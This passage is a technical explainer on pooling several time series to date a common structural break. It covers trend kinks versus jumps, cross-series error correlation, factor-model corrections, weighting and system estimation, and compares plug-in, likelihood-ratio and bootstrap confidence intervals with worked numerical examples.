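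With stationary noise, detecting a slope change depends more on the length of the record than on the number of series. Baltagi, Kao and Liu (2019), in *Testing for Shifts in a Time Trend Panel Data Model*, show that the smallest slope change their test can detect in N series over T periods is then proportional to 1/(√N × T^1.5). Doubling the number of series lowers this threshold by a factor of 1.4, and doubling the number of periods lowers it by a factor of 2.8. The old and new trend lines keep moving apart after the break, so later observations make the change easier to detect. They help less with dating the break, because we still have to extend the new line back to where it left the old one. If the noise has a unit root, doubling either N or T lowers the threshold by a factor of 1.4.

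### When the trend also jumps

Econometricians call a kink a connected break. If the trend also jumps, the break is disconnected and behaves much like a jump in a series without a trend, because the observations right after it are well away from the old line. Distant observations still determine the two lines, but the point where the lines cross no longer gives the break date.

If the trend jumps by 2σ and its slope changes by 0.1σ per period, the formula for a jump gives a 95% interval of 2.75 periods on either side of the estimated break date. Over that range, the slope change alters the distance between the two trend lines by less than 0.3σ, so it barely affects the estimated date. A longer record hardly narrows the interval, but pooling four independent series cuts it to about a quarter of its width.

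Chang and Perron (2016), in *Inference on A Structural Break in Trend with fractionally Integrated Errors*, find a related difference for noise with long memory, in which shocks fade very slowly. For connected trends, the estimated date converges more slowly the longer the memory. When the researcher allows for a jump, the rate is the same over a wide range of memory, because the estimate then depends mainly on a few observations near the break and much less on averages over the whole record, which long memory makes less precise.

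Allowing for a jump when there is none makes the break date harder to estimate. In a record of 400 periods with σ = 1, a slope change of 0.1 and no jump, a date ten periods too late fits better than the true date in about 0.6% of samples if the researcher makes the two lines meet. This rises to roughly 18% if the lines are free to jump, because only the ten misplaced observations are evidence against the false date, and they lie close to both lines. Pooling also helps less when a jump is allowed, because the loss of fit from moving the date then grows roughly with the cube of the distance, so it takes about eight series to halve the interval.

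The distribution of the estimated break dates has two peaks when the researcher allows the intercept to change, whether or not it does. Perron and Zhu reported this earlier, and Deng and Perron (2006) confirm it in *A comparison of alternative asymptotic frameworks to analyse a structural change*. Moving the date by a few periods barely changes the fit, and the search usually finds a date before or after the true one that happens to fit the noise better. One common approximation of the distribution, which rescales the trend to run from 0 to 1, does not reproduce the two peaks.

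Forcing the lines to meet when the trend jumped is the opposite mistake, and it biases the date. If a series jumps up by 1 and its slope rises by 0.1, the old and new lines cross ten periods before the break. In a long record, the search will put the date near that crossing point, and adding series with the same pattern will only make the wrong date look more precise. The break that Epoch AI reports for reasoning models has this pattern.

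## What if the series' errors are correlated?

Noise that the series share does not cancel when a researcher pools them. For example, a recession lowers growth in many countries at once, and a change in interest rates moves most share prices in the same direction. As a result, ten series with a pairwise error correlation of 0.5 give a slightly less precise date for a shared jump than two independent series would.

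### The effective number of series

Let ρ be the cross-series correlation, meaning the correlation between the noise in two series in the same period. Suppose that ρ is the same for every pair, and that all N series have the same jump δ and noise σ. The noise in each series then behaves like the sum of two parts. One part, with variance ρσ², is identical in all the series. The other, with variance (1−ρ)σ², is independent across series. When we average the series, the independent parts shrink but the shared part remains, so the noise in the average has variance

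σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/N).

The average still jumps by δ. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent series that would date the break equally well:

effective number of series = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ).

| Number of series | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| Ceiling, 1/ρ | none | 2 | 1.25 |

For a jump of one standard deviation, ten independent series narrow the 95% interval from 11 periods either side to 1.1. With ρ = 0.5, ten series narrow it only to 6 periods, and adding another 90 narrows it only to 5.6. For a kink, the interval narrows with the square root of the effective number of series, so at ρ = 0.5 adding more series can never shorten it by more than 29%. In the monthly example where one series gave 7.8 months either side, three series give 4.5 months if they are independent, 6.4 months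 at ρ = 0.5 and 7.3 months at ρ = 0.8.

A researcher who overlooks the correlation will also report too short an interval. With ten such series and ρ = 0.5, Bai's interval for independent series would need to be 5.5 times as long. If the jumps are small enough that rounding to whole periods matters little, the nominal 95% interval contains the true date only about 58% of the time.

The ceiling exists because every series is correlated with every other. If the correlation is instead 0.5 between neighbouring series and halves with each further place of separation, 100 series are worth about 34 independent ones, and 200 are worth about twice as many. In *Change Point Estimation in Panel Data with Temporal and Cross-sectional Dependence*, Bhattacharjee, Banerjee and Michailidis (2019) prove more generally that the least-squares date converges as fast as it would with independent series if a measure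 of overall dependence stays bounded as the panel grows, and more slowly if the measure grows with the number of series. For equal correlations, the square of their measure is proportional to 1 + (N−1)ρ, the denominator of the effective number of series.

### The general measure of precision

Real series differ in their jumps, noise and correlations. The quantity that governs precision in the general case is δ′Σ⁻¹δ. Here δ is the list of the N jumps, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table with N rows and N columns. Its diagonal contains the noise variance of each series, and the other cells contain the covariance of each pair, which is their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations. (In front of indexed terms such as δᵢ², Σ still means a sum.)

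The expression δ′Σ⁻¹δ is the highest ratio of squared jump to noise variance that any weighted sum of the series can achieve, where the weights may be negative. This ratio determines how well the weighted sum dates the break, just as it does for a single series.

For a jump, the 95% interval extends 11/(δ′Σ⁻¹δ) periods on either side of the estimated break date, where δ holds the jump sizes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise across series. For a kink, δ holds the slope changes, and the interval's width is proportional to 1/√(δ′Σ⁻¹δ). If the noise is independent across series, δ′Σ⁻¹δ reduces to the sum of δᵢ²/σᵢ². If the noise is correlated over time, long-run variances and covariances replace the ordinary ones.

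For two series with jumps d₁ and d₂, measured in standard deviations, it equals

(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1−ρ²).

Positively correlated noise tends to move two series in the same direction, so jumps in the same direction are harder to distinguish from noise than jumps in opposite directions. At ρ = 0.8, two upward jumps of one standard deviation give a squared signal-to-noise ratio of 1.1, barely more than the 1 from a single series, while one upward and one downward jump of the same size give 10.

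In general, the search for the date achieves this precision only if it accounts for the correlation. Tveten, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020) do this in *Scalable changepoint and anomaly detection in cross-correlated data* by weighting the residuals with Σ⁻¹. For two series with σ = 1 and residuals r₁ and r₂, the misfit in each period becomes (r₁² + r₂² − 2ρr₁r₂)/(1−ρ²) instead of r₁² + r₂². At ρ = 0.8, residuals of 1 and 1 give a misfit of 1.1, but residuals of 1 and −1 give 10, because shared noise rarely moves the two series in opposite directions.

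### A series that did not break can still help

A correlated series can make the estimated break date more precise even if it has no break itself, because a researcher can use it to subtract the shared noise. The rising series from the earlier examples, 3, 5, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8, 7, jumps after its fourth observation, but its low fifth observation moved the estimate to date 5. Suppose we have a companion series with a constant true mean and similar noise: 9, 11, 10, 11, 8, 9, 11, 10. Its fifth observation is low too. Subtracting the companion from the rising series gives −6, −6, −6, −7, −3, −3, −3, −3, which makes the jump after the fourth observation obvious.

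The table shows the sum of squared residuals for the rising series alone, for ordinary pooling of the two series, and for the difference between them.

| Candidate date | Rising series alone | Both series, ordinary pooling | Rising series minus companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.71 | 21.71 | 19.71 |
| 2 | 15.33 | 24.17 | 16.83 |
| 3 | 12.00 | 20.80 | 12.80 |
| 4 | 7.00 | 14.75 | **0.75** |
| 5 | **4.80** | **13.60** | 9.20 |
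| 6 | 6.00 | 13.83 | 14.83 |
| 7 | 16.00 | 24.86 | 18.86 |

Ordinary pooling leaves the estimate at date 5 because it does not account for the two series being low in the same period.

If the errors in both series have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, it is best to subtract ρ times the companion. This leaves the jump at δ and lowers the noise variance from σ² to (1−ρ²)σ², so δ′Σ⁻¹δ rises by a factor of 1/(1−ρ²). With a known correlation of 0.8, that factor is about 2.8. The interval for a jump of one standard deviation then shrinks from 11 periods on either side to 4, and the interval for the kink in the monthly example shrinks from 7.8 months to 4.7. At ρ = 0.5, the factor is only 1.3.

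How much the companion helps depends on its own jump. In the next table, the main series jumps by one standard deviation and ρ is 0.8.

| Companion's jump, in standard deviations | 95% interval using the correlation, periods either side | 95% interval with ordinary pooling, periods either side |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| −0.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 14.4 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 11.9 |
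| 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

If a companion series jumps by ρ times as much as the main series, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, adding it does not make the estimated break date more precise, even with the best weights. Under ordinary pooling, adding a companion with half the main series' jump makes the estimate less precise than using the main series alone.

Subtraction can make the estimate less precise if the companion series also broke. If the companion jumped by 0.8 standard deviations and the researcher subtracts 0.8 times its value, only 36% of the main series' jump remains and the interval widens to 31 periods on either side. Letting both series change at the candidate date avoids this problem and loses little precision in a long record.

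Qu and Perron (2007), in *Estimating and Testing Structural Changes in Multivariate Regressions*, provide a method for these cases. The method estimates a system of equations by quasi-maximum likelihood, choosing the dates and coefficients that would make the data most probable if the noise were normal. The likelihood includes the covariance matrix, and the researcher can let a break affect all the equations or only some. In their survey, Casini and Perron call the efficiency gains from such systems substantial. They add that imposing correct restrictions has no first-order effect on the distribution of the estimated date in large samples. A researcher who knows that the companion did not break therefore gains little precision by imposing this in a long record. Casini and Perron still recommend imposing correct restrictions, because more precise coefficient estimates improve the interval's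 coverage in finite samples.

Tveten and colleagues found a similar benefit when detecting temporary changes in the mean, a problem that arose in sensor data from an industrial pump. In a simulated example with ten series and a correlation of 0.5, their method detected changes that affected only one or two series. A version that ignored the correlation missed them. The formula for dating has the same pattern. With ten series and ρ = 0.5, δ′Σ⁻¹δ is 1.8 if all ten jump by one standard deviation, 5.5 if five do, and 1.8 if only one does. The series that don't jump help separate the shared noise from the jumps in the others.

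### Common factors in large panels

A covariance matrix for 100 series contains 100 variances and 4,950 covariances, too many to estimate reliably from most records. Econometricians therefore often assume that a few common factors cause the correlation. Horváth, Hušková and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation of the Time of Change in Panel Data*, write the noise in series i in period t as

γᵢηₜ + eᵢₜ,

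where ηₜ is the factor, eᵢₜ is the series' own noise and γᵢ is the loading, which measures how strongly the series responds to the factor. For growth rates, the factor might be the world business cycle, with a high loading for a country that exports a lot.

They analyse an estimator closely related to pooled least squares that ignores the factor. The factor's effect on precision depends on Σδᵢγᵢ, the sum over all series of the jump multiplied by the loading. If this sum is negligible compared with √(Σδᵢ²), the factor does not affect the distribution of the estimated date in large panels. If the two are of similar size, the factor adds to the variance that determines the interval. If the sum is much larger, the factor alone determines the precision, and the error in periods is of order (Σδᵢγᵢ)²/(Σδᵢ²)². With equal jumps and equal loadings, this is ρσ²/δ² for any number of series, which again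 gives the ceiling of 1/ρ. If upward and downward jumps are equally common among series with the same loadings, the products cancel and the factor has little effect.

The estimated date is exactly right in the limit only if Σδᵢ² grows without bound and Σδᵢγᵢ becomes small relative to it. Horváth and colleagues concede that this may seem restrictive, because it rules out the ordinary case of fixed jumps and fixed loadings. They also require Σγᵢ² to grow more slowly than √(TΣδᵢ²). If jumps and loadings are of similar size in all the series, this last condition requires many more periods than series.

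A similar restriction applies when testing for a break. Horváth and colleagues cite an earlier result that, with fixed loadings, a standard panel test will eventually detect a break whether or not there is one. A run of high or low factor values moves many series together, and a method that assumes independent noise treats this movement as a break.

The same mechanism explains why Kim (2011) found no gain from adding series when the loadings are correlated with the sizes of the trend breaks. *A new test for common breaks* describes that result as a failure of consistency.

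### Estimating the factors or removing them

Kim (2014), in *Common breaks in time trends for large panel data*, restores the gain from pooling by estimating the break date jointly with the factors. Kim analyses an iterative solution and a global one, which are equivalent in large panels and converge faster than the simple estimator that ignores the factors. Kim also derives their limiting distributions, which researchers can use to compute valid confidence intervals.

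Using the correlation can make the estimated break date much more precise. Suppose the loadings are known and 100 series have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and ρ = 0.5. Half of them jump by 0.5 and the other half by 1.5. Ordinary pooled least squares gives a 95% interval of 3.6 periods on either side, and using the correlation cuts this to 0.2 periods. The factor moves all these series by the same amount, so it cannot produce the same pattern as a break that moves half of them three times as far as the rest.

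But if all 100 series jump by 1, the interval stays at 5.6 periods even if we know the loadings exactly. The break then looks exactly like a lasting shift in the factor, so we can date it only as well as we could date a jump in the factor. This holds whenever the jumps are proportional to the loadings. Factor corrections therefore help most when the break affects the series in a different pattern than the shared noise does.

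Baltagi, Feng and Kao (2015), in *Estimation of Heterogeneous Panels with Structural Breaks*, study regressions in which the effect of some explanatory variables on an outcome changes at a shared date. They use cross-sectional averages as stand-ins for the factors, a method Pesaran introduced in 2006. Each variable depends partly on the factors and is partly specific to its series. Averaging a variable over many series removes most of the specific part and leaves a combination of the factors. The researcher adds these averages to every series' regression as explanatory variables, then searches for the date by least squares as usual. Baltagi and colleagues prove that the estimated date is consistent and that the estimated coefficients have the same large-sample distribution as if the date were known.

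Westerlund (2019), in *Common Breaks in Means for Cross-Correlated Fixed-T Panel Data*, removes the factors from the data, then applies an existing estimator for uncorrelated panels. The estimated date is consistent as the number of series grows, even if the number of periods is fixed, so the method suits panels of many short series.

Averages can stand in for the factors only if they contain them. Baltagi, Feng and Wang (2024) set out the conditions for this in *Nonstationary Heterogeneous Panels with Multiple Structural Changes*, which extends the method to factors with a unit root. There can be no more factors than averaged variables, and the loadings must not cancel. If a factor raises a variable in half the series and lowers it equally in the other half, it does not affect that variable's average. The approach also requires the series to break at the same dates.

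The loadings must also be stable, unless the researcher models their changes. If a loading changes, a correction based on its old value removes too much or too little of the factor. Baltagi, Feng and Wang treat changes in loadings as additional breaks and estimate their dates along with those of the other breaks.

They average only the explanatory variables. If a panel has none, the only averages available are those of the series themselves, and these contain the break. Subtracting their average removes the factor, but it also removes all of the break except the differences between the jumps. If every series rises by 3, for example, so does the average, and subtracting it removes the break entirely.

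### Why three or four series are too few for factor methods

Suppose a factor accounts for half of the noise variance in each series. The series' own noise then makes up 1% of the noise variance in an average of 100 series but 20% in an average of four, so the average of four is a poor measure of the factor. Each series also makes up a quarter of that average, so if only one of the four jumps, subtracting the average removes a quarter of its jump and gives the other three a false jump in the opposite direction.

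Estimating the factor and its loadings does not solve the problem, because with only three series the researcher cannot use the data to show that a one-factor model is wrong. The model has three loadings and the series have three pairwise correlations, so the model can match almost any correlations. Checking that the loadings are stable is even harder, because the researcher has to estimate them separately on each side of the break.

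For a few series, such as the main measures of AI progress, estimating the covariance matrix directly is simpler, and Qu and Perron's approach can use the estimates. The matrix has six distinct entries for three series and ten for four. If the noise is normal and independent over time, an estimated correlation of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 periods of data and 0.08 with 20.

Misjudging the correlation slightly does little damage. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the researcher subtracts 0.9 times a non-breaking companion, the precision term still rises by a factor of 2.7 instead of 2.8. A large error can make the date estimate less precise than it would be without the companion. If the true correlation is only 0.3, subtracting 0.8 times the companion raises the noise variance by 16%.

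## How are the pooled date and its interval computed?

Pooled least squares adds up the squared residuals of all the series without adjusting for how noisy each one is, so the noisiest series can determine the estimated date. Better estimators give noisy series less weight and use the correlations between series. On the same simulated data, some methods for computing the interval give intervals three times as long as others, and some give intervals that miss the true date far more often than they should.

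### Giving noisy series less weight

Bai describes a two-step procedure for independent series. The researcher first finds the date by ordinary pooled least squares and estimates each series' noise variance from its residuals at that date. Then, for every candidate date, the researcher divides each series' squared residuals by its noise variance, adds them up across all the series, and chooses the date with the smallest total.

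This example uses the original series from the first section (3, 5, 4, 4, 7, 6, 8, 7) and a noisier invented series (6, 12, 8, 10, 10, 15, 12, 18). The true mean of each series rises after the fourth period.

| Candidate date | Quiet series | Noisy series | Unweighted sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.86 | 68.86 | 83.71 | 18.61 |
| 2 | 16.00 | 86.83 | 102.83 | 22.00 |
| 3 | 11.20 | 66.67 | 77.87 | 16.31 |
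| 4 | **4.00** | 56.75 | 60.75 | **10.92** |
| 5 | 11.20 | **38.80** | **50.00** | 12.00 |
| 6 | 11.33 | 66.83 | 78.17 | 16.41 |
| 7 | 19.43 | 51.71 | 71.14 | 18.41 |

The unweighted sum gives date 5 because the noisy series dominates it. At that date, the noise variances are 11.2/6 = 1.87 and 38.8/6 = 6.47. The divisor is 6 instead of 8 because each series has two fitted averages. Dividing each series' term in the sum by its variance moves the estimate to date 4.

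Quasi-maximum likelihood gives similar weights in a single step. For each candidate date k, the researcher computes the variance of every series before and after the date, and chooses the date that minimises

kΣ log sᵢ₁² + (T−k)Σ log sᵢ₂²,

where sᵢ₁² and sᵢ₂² are the two variances of series i. Multiplying a series by 10 adds the same constant to this expression at every date, so the scale of a series cannot affect the result.

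In large samples, weighting never makes the date less precise. It replaces Bai's scale A = (Σδᵢ²)²/Σ(δᵢ²σᵢ²) with B = Σ(δᵢ²/σᵢ²), and the 95% interval for a jump becomes 11/B periods on either side. To compare the two, write δᵢ² as the product of δᵢσᵢ and δᵢ/σᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

(Σδᵢ²)² ≤ Σ(δᵢ²σᵢ²) × Σ(δᵢ²/σᵢ²),

so A cannot exceed B. They are equal if all the series that jump have the same noise. In the earlier example of two series with jumps of 1 and noise of 1 and 3, the quiet series alone gave an interval of 11 periods either side and unweighted pooling gave 27.5. Weighted pooling gives 9.9.

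The inequality uses the true variances, which the researcher has to estimate. With normal noise, an estimated variance has a standard error of about 14% of its true value in a record of 100 periods and 33% in a record of 20. If the series are about equally noisy, weighting a short record by its estimated variance can therefore make the pooled date slightly less accurate.

The quasi-likelihood also uses changes in the variance of the noise. Suppose the variance of series i changes by a proportion dᵢ at the break. If the noise is normal and the changes are small, Bai's result implies that B rises by half the sum of the dᵢ². A 50% rise in variance then adds 0.125, as much as a jump of 0.35 standard deviations. Weighted least squares can miss the break if the researcher uses separate variances before and after it. In Bai's example, the mean and the standard deviation of a series both double,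 so dividing each part of the record by its own standard deviation makes the break disappear.

### Estimating the series as a system

Qu and Perron's system likelihood also accounts for correlation between series. The researcher can let the covariance matrix change at the break or hold it constant.

If there are several breaks, trying every combination of dates soon becomes impractical. A record of 200 periods has 1.3 million possible sets of three break dates, but only 20,100 segments of consecutive periods. The researcher fits the system once to each admissible segment and stores the likelihood. Dynamic programming then finds the best combination. For any given date of the last of three breaks, the best first two are the best pair for the periods before it, so the algorithm can build the solution for three breaks from the stored solutions for two. The number of operations is at most proportional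 to the square of the number of periods, however many breaks there are.

For jumps, Bai suggests the simpler alternative of finding one break, splitting the record there, and searching each part for another. This can fail for kinks, because a search for one kink may return a date between two true ones.

Kim and colleagues describe sysbreak, an R package that implements Qu and Perron's method. It handles ordinary regressions, equations with different explanatory variables, and vector autoregressions, in which each series depends on past values of all the series. It also covers ordered breaks, where one group of equations changes shortly before another. Each regime must contain a minimum share of the record, 15% by default.

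The user can specify which coefficients may change. The package first estimates the dates allowing all coefficients to change, then alternates between estimating the restricted coefficients and updating the dates until both stop changing. Kim and colleagues modelled US output, house prices and interest rates over 199 quarters. When all 12 coefficients could change, they dated the break to the end of 1982, with a 95% interval of eight quarters on either side. When only the three coefficients on past house prices could change, the estimate moved to early 1985 and the interval grew to 20 quarters on either side. Correct restrictions should hardly affect precision in a long record, so the wider interval suggests that other coefficients changed too.

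A false restriction does not always move the estimated date. In simulated data with 20 series and 300 periods, Kim and colleagues held the intercepts constant although they actually varied. Both estimated break dates were still correct, but the estimated coefficients were distorted.

*Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (Ditzen, Karavias and Westerlund, 2021) presents xtbreak for the statistical program Stata. xtbreak tests for breaks in a single series or a panel, estimates their number and dates, and reports intervals. In a panel, it can use averages of the explanatory variables to remove common factors. However, its panel model gives every series the same coefficients, so each explanatory variable must have the same effect in all of them. The theory also requires many more series than periods, whereas sysbreak suits panels with many more periods than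 series.

Penalised methods estimate the number of common breaks and their dates together. Qian and Su (2016) let the coefficients change in every period but penalise each change. With a large enough penalty, most of the estimated changes are exactly zero, and the periods with non-zero changes are the estimated break dates. Li, Qian and Su (2016) extend this approach to panels with common factors. These methods are meant for panels with many series. Their results depend on the size of the penalty, which the researcher usually chooses with an information criterion.

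### Why plug-in intervals are too short

The quickest way to get an interval is to plug estimates into the limiting distribution of the estimated date. The researcher estimates the date, the jumps and the noise, computes B or the more general δ′Σ⁻¹δ, and divides 11 by the result. Both sysbreak and xtbreak report these intervals. The theory assumes that the breaks are small but certain to exist. In Bai's simulations, the intervals missed the true date too often when there were only a few series.

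Part of the problem is that the researcher measures the jump at the date that makes it look largest. For any candidate date k, the sum of squared residuals equals the total variation around a single average minus

k(T−k)/T × (average after − average before)².

The date with the smallest sum is therefore the one with the largest difference between the two averages, apart from the factor k(T−k)/T. Choosing this date overstates the jump and understates the noise, and both errors shorten the interval.

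For example, the search returns date 3 for the falling series used earlier (9, 10, 9, 7, 6, 6, 5, 7), although the true date is 4.

| | Measured at date 3 (chosen) | Measured at date 4 (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall | 3.13 | 2.75 |
| Estimated noise variance | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| 95% interval before rounding, periods either side | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The interval computed at the chosen date is 60% shorter than it would be at the true date. The difference shrinks as the break gets larger or the number of series grows, because the chosen date is then rarely far from the true date. In a large panel, errors in the many estimated jumps still inflate A, which is the other bias described earlier.

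Casini and Perron found that the limiting distribution itself understates the uncertainty about small breaks, so better estimates of the jump would not solve the whole problem.

### Inverting a likelihood-ratio test

A researcher can test every candidate date against the data instead of measuring a distance from the estimated date. Eo and Morley (2015), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, apply this method to Qu and Perron's systems. For each date, the researcher re-estimates the coefficients and computes the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between the highest log-likelihood at any date and the log-likelihood at this one. The confidence set contains every date whose statistic is no higher than a critical value.

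For a change in the mean with noise that is uncorrelated over time, the critical value is −2 log(1 − √c), where c is the confidence level. This gives 5.94 for 90%, 7.35 for 95% and 10.59 for 99%.

If the pooled rising and falling series from the earlier example have independent, normal noise with the same variance, the statistic for a date is NT times the logarithm of the ratio of that date's sum of squared residuals to the smallest sum for any date.

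| Candidate date | Pooled sum | Likelihood-ratio statistic | In the 95% set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.57 | 13.80 | No |
| 2 | 25.17 | 9.67 | No |
| 3 | 15.47 | 1.88 | Yes |
| 4 | 13.75 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 17.60 | 3.95 | Yes |
| 6 | 22.83 | 8.11 | No |
| 7 | 37.71 | 16.14 | No |

The set is 3 to 5. The plug-in interval is the same here because A is about 12 and Bai's rule rounds 11/12 up to one period on either side.

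Eo and Morley show that in large samples, the 95% likelihood-ratio set for a jump in one series has an expected length of about 12σ²/δ² periods, compared with 22σ²/δ² for the plug-in interval. The plug-in interval depends only on the estimated jump and noise, whereas the likelihood-ratio set also reflects how sharply the fit worsens around the estimated date in the actual sample. With several series, δ′Σ⁻¹δ replaces δ²/σ² in both formulas. Switching from the plug-in interval to the likelihood-ratio set then shortens the interval about as much as adding 77% more independent series.

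Eo and Morley checked this in 1,000 simulated samples of a single series with a jump in the middle. They included Elliott and Müller's method, which keeps a candidate date if, once the model allows for a break at that date, a test finds no sign of another.

| Method, 95% level | 500 periods, jump of 1.06σ: coverage | Average length | 1,000 periods, jump of 0.89σ: coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
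| Likelihood ratio | 97% | 13.9 | 97% | 18.2 |
| Plug-in | 97% | 22.7 | 95% | 30.8 |
| Elliott and Müller | 95% | 43.1 | 95% | 69.3 |

Elliott and Müller's sets have the most accurate coverage but are about three times as long as the likelihood-ratio sets. Their expected length also grows with the length of the record, even if the jump stays the same. The method allows only one break.

These are long records with clear breaks. In Casini and Perron's simulations of 100 periods, the likelihood-ratio set often covered the true date more than 95% of the time. For small and moderate breaks, it was sometimes much longer than the plug-in interval, partly because plug-in intervals for such breaks are too short. More seriously, the likelihood-ratio set had poor coverage for breaks of every size in a model where the noise variance depended on the explanatory variable.

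Eo and Morley's theory also excludes trending explanatory variables, so the critical value of 7.35 does not apply to a kink in a trend.

### Keeping the most probable dates

Casini and Perron build their confidence set from the distribution of the estimated break date. When the break is small, this distribution can have three peaks, and a single interval around the estimate describes it badly. They therefore use a highest-density region, which adds the most probable dates until their total probability reaches 95%, even if those dates do not form one continuous range.

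The researcher estimates the date and the coefficients by least squares and plugs the estimates into an approximation that accounts for the length of the record and the position of the break. The researcher then simulates the distribution of the dating error and finds its highest-density region, which gives the set of dates. The theory covers one equation with one break. It treats the observations as increasingly frequent measurements over a fixed span of time, with noise that becomes larger near the break.

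In one simulated sample, the effect of an explanatory variable changed by only 0.3 after period 35 of 100. Least squares put the break at period 70. The plug-in interval covered 55 periods and missed the true date. The highest-density set consisted of periods 1 to 12 and 18 to 100, which includes the true date but hardly narrows it down. When the change was 1.5, the estimate was period 36, and the two methods gave sets of eight and nine periods that both contained the true date.

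Casini and Perron tried ten models with 100 periods each. Coverage was close to 95% for both small and large breaks. The sets were always shorter on average than Elliott and Müller's, by 5% to 40% for small and moderate breaks and by 40% to 70% for larger ones. With moderately autocorrelated noise and a jump of 0.6 after period 20, for instance, the average length was 51 periods, compared with 79 for Elliott and Müller's.

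### The bootstrap and a comparison of seven intervals

A bootstrap uses simulated panels, with the same numbers of series and periods as the data, instead of the limiting distribution. The researcher fits the model, simulates many panels with a break at the estimated date, and estimates the date again in each one. The errors in these estimates show how far the original estimate is likely to be from the true date.

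Wang and Shao compared seven 95% intervals for the date of a jump in 50 or 150 series, observed over 50, 100 or 200 periods. The jump came after 20% or 50% of the record, and the noise was normally distributed and independent over time. They used four patterns of correlation between the series and simulated 3,000 panels for each setting.

Five of the intervals use Wang and Shao's own estimator. It compares the averages before and after each candidate date, as least squares does, but leaves out the products of each observation with itself. Those products contain squared noise, which inflates the estimated jumps in a large panel. Two of the five are plug-in intervals, one with the true value of the scale that determines precision and one with an estimate. The other three are bootstraps:

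- One gives each series its own estimated jump in the artificial panels.
- Another estimates the sum of the squared jumps without the inflation and spreads it equally over the series.
- The third resamples the observations before and after the estimated date separately.

The other two intervals are Bai's plug-in interval and a least-squares bootstrap adapted from Bhattacharjee and colleagues. The table shows results for 50 series and 100 periods, with jumps between −0.5 and 0.5 standard deviations. Interval lengths are in periods.

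| Interval | Independent series, break after period 50: coverage | Length | Independent series, break after period 20: coverage | Length | Correlation of 0.5 between all pairs, break after period 50: coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, true scale | 79% | 4.9 | 74% | 7.6 | 85% | 60 |
| Plug-in, estimated scale | 76% | 5.6 | 77% | 9.8 | 59% | 40 |
| Bootstrap, separate jumps | 85% | 6.4 | 73% | 6.2 | 66% | 52 |
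| Bootstrap, equal jumps | 96% | 16.6 | 90% | 34.5 | 68% | 57 |
| Bootstrap, resampled data | 89% | 8.1 | 81% | 9.7 | 66% | 51 |
| Bai's plug-in | 78% | 4.3 | 63% | 3.4 | 19% | 2.7 |
| Least-squares bootstrap | 78% | 4.0 | 61% | 3.2 | 51% | 23 |

For independent series with a break in the middle, only the bootstrap with equal jumps reached 95% coverage, and its intervals were about four times as long as Bai's. The plug-in interval covered the break date only 79% of the time even when it used the true scale, so errors in the estimated jumps cannot be the only cause of poor coverage. Wang and Shao attribute the poor coverage mainly to the limiting distribution, which assumes a rate of convergence that does not suit every panel.

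Doubling the record to 200 periods improved the intervals. For independent series with a break in the middle, Bai's interval then covered the break date 91% of the time and was 3.8 periods long. The bootstrap intervals based on Wang and Shao's estimator covered it 94% to 97% of the time and were 4.6 to 6 periods long.

Strong correlation between the series reduced coverage far more. Bai's interval, which assumes the series are independent, contained the true date in only 19% of samples and spanned less than three periods. No bootstrap interval reached 70% coverage. With 200 periods, the three bootstraps based on Wang and Shao's estimator did reach 95% or more, but their intervals were 40 to 123 periods long.

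### What suits three to five short series

Qu and Perron's likelihood with a single break suits so few series, but holding the covariance matrix constant across the break is safer. If the matrix may change and there are four series, each with its own intercept and slope in each regime, the researcher needs at least six observations per regime to compute the likelihood and many more for a reliable result. If the series are only weakly correlated, Bai's two-step weights are simpler and need fewer estimates.

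For kinks, the usual regression with a new intercept and slope after the break also allows a jump, which makes the date less certain. A researcher who is confident that the trends did not jump can instead search over candidate dates, fitting two connected lines to every series for each date and weighting the residuals with the inverse covariance matrix.

The curve of misfit also gives an interval. For a clear kink with noise that is uncorrelated over time, the weighted misfit m periods from its minimum is higher than the minimum by about m² divided by the variance of the estimated date. The estimated date is approximately normal, so the 95% critical value is 1.96², or 3.84, and the interval contains the dates whose weighted misfit is within 3.84 of the minimum. Using 7.35, the critical value for jumps, would make the interval 38% too wide.

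This approximation is unreliable for small kinks and short records, so a bootstrap is a useful check. The researcher should resample the residuals of all the series together, period by period, to preserve the correlation between series. If the noise is correlated over time, they should resample blocks of consecutive periods instead of single periods.

Wang and Shao's simulations had at least 50 series, and Casini and Perron's had one series of 100 periods, so neither shows how well an interval works for four series with 20 observations each. The researcher can find out by simulating panels with the same dimensions, noise and correlation as the data and counting how often the interval contains the true date. The estimated break sizes are probably too large, so it is worth repeating the simulation with smaller breaks. If a nominal 95% interval contains the date in only 80% of these panels,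 the researcher can raise the nominal level until the simulated coverage reaches 95%.

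## What has pooling achieved in economic and financial data?

A joint model of US output and consumption narrows the 95% confidence set for one well-known break from 18 quarters to 8, about what theory predicts for two equally informative series. In stock market data from 61 countries, pooling dates a break to within a week on either side. It is hard to tell how much of this precision comes from pooling, and even harder to check whether the dates are correct.

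### Output growth in Europe and the United States

Bai and colleagues tried their method on two groups of series. One was average output growth in France, Germany and Italy, and the other was average growth in US output, consumption and investment.

Theory gives a stronger reason to expect a common break in the US series than in the series from three countries, which could slow down at different times. In the standard neoclassical growth model, productivity determines how fast consumption, investment and output grow in the long run, so a lasting change in productivity growth changes the mean growth rate of all three. But the links that give the US series a common break also expose them to the same short-run shocks, and the resulting correlation in their noise reduces the gain from pooling.

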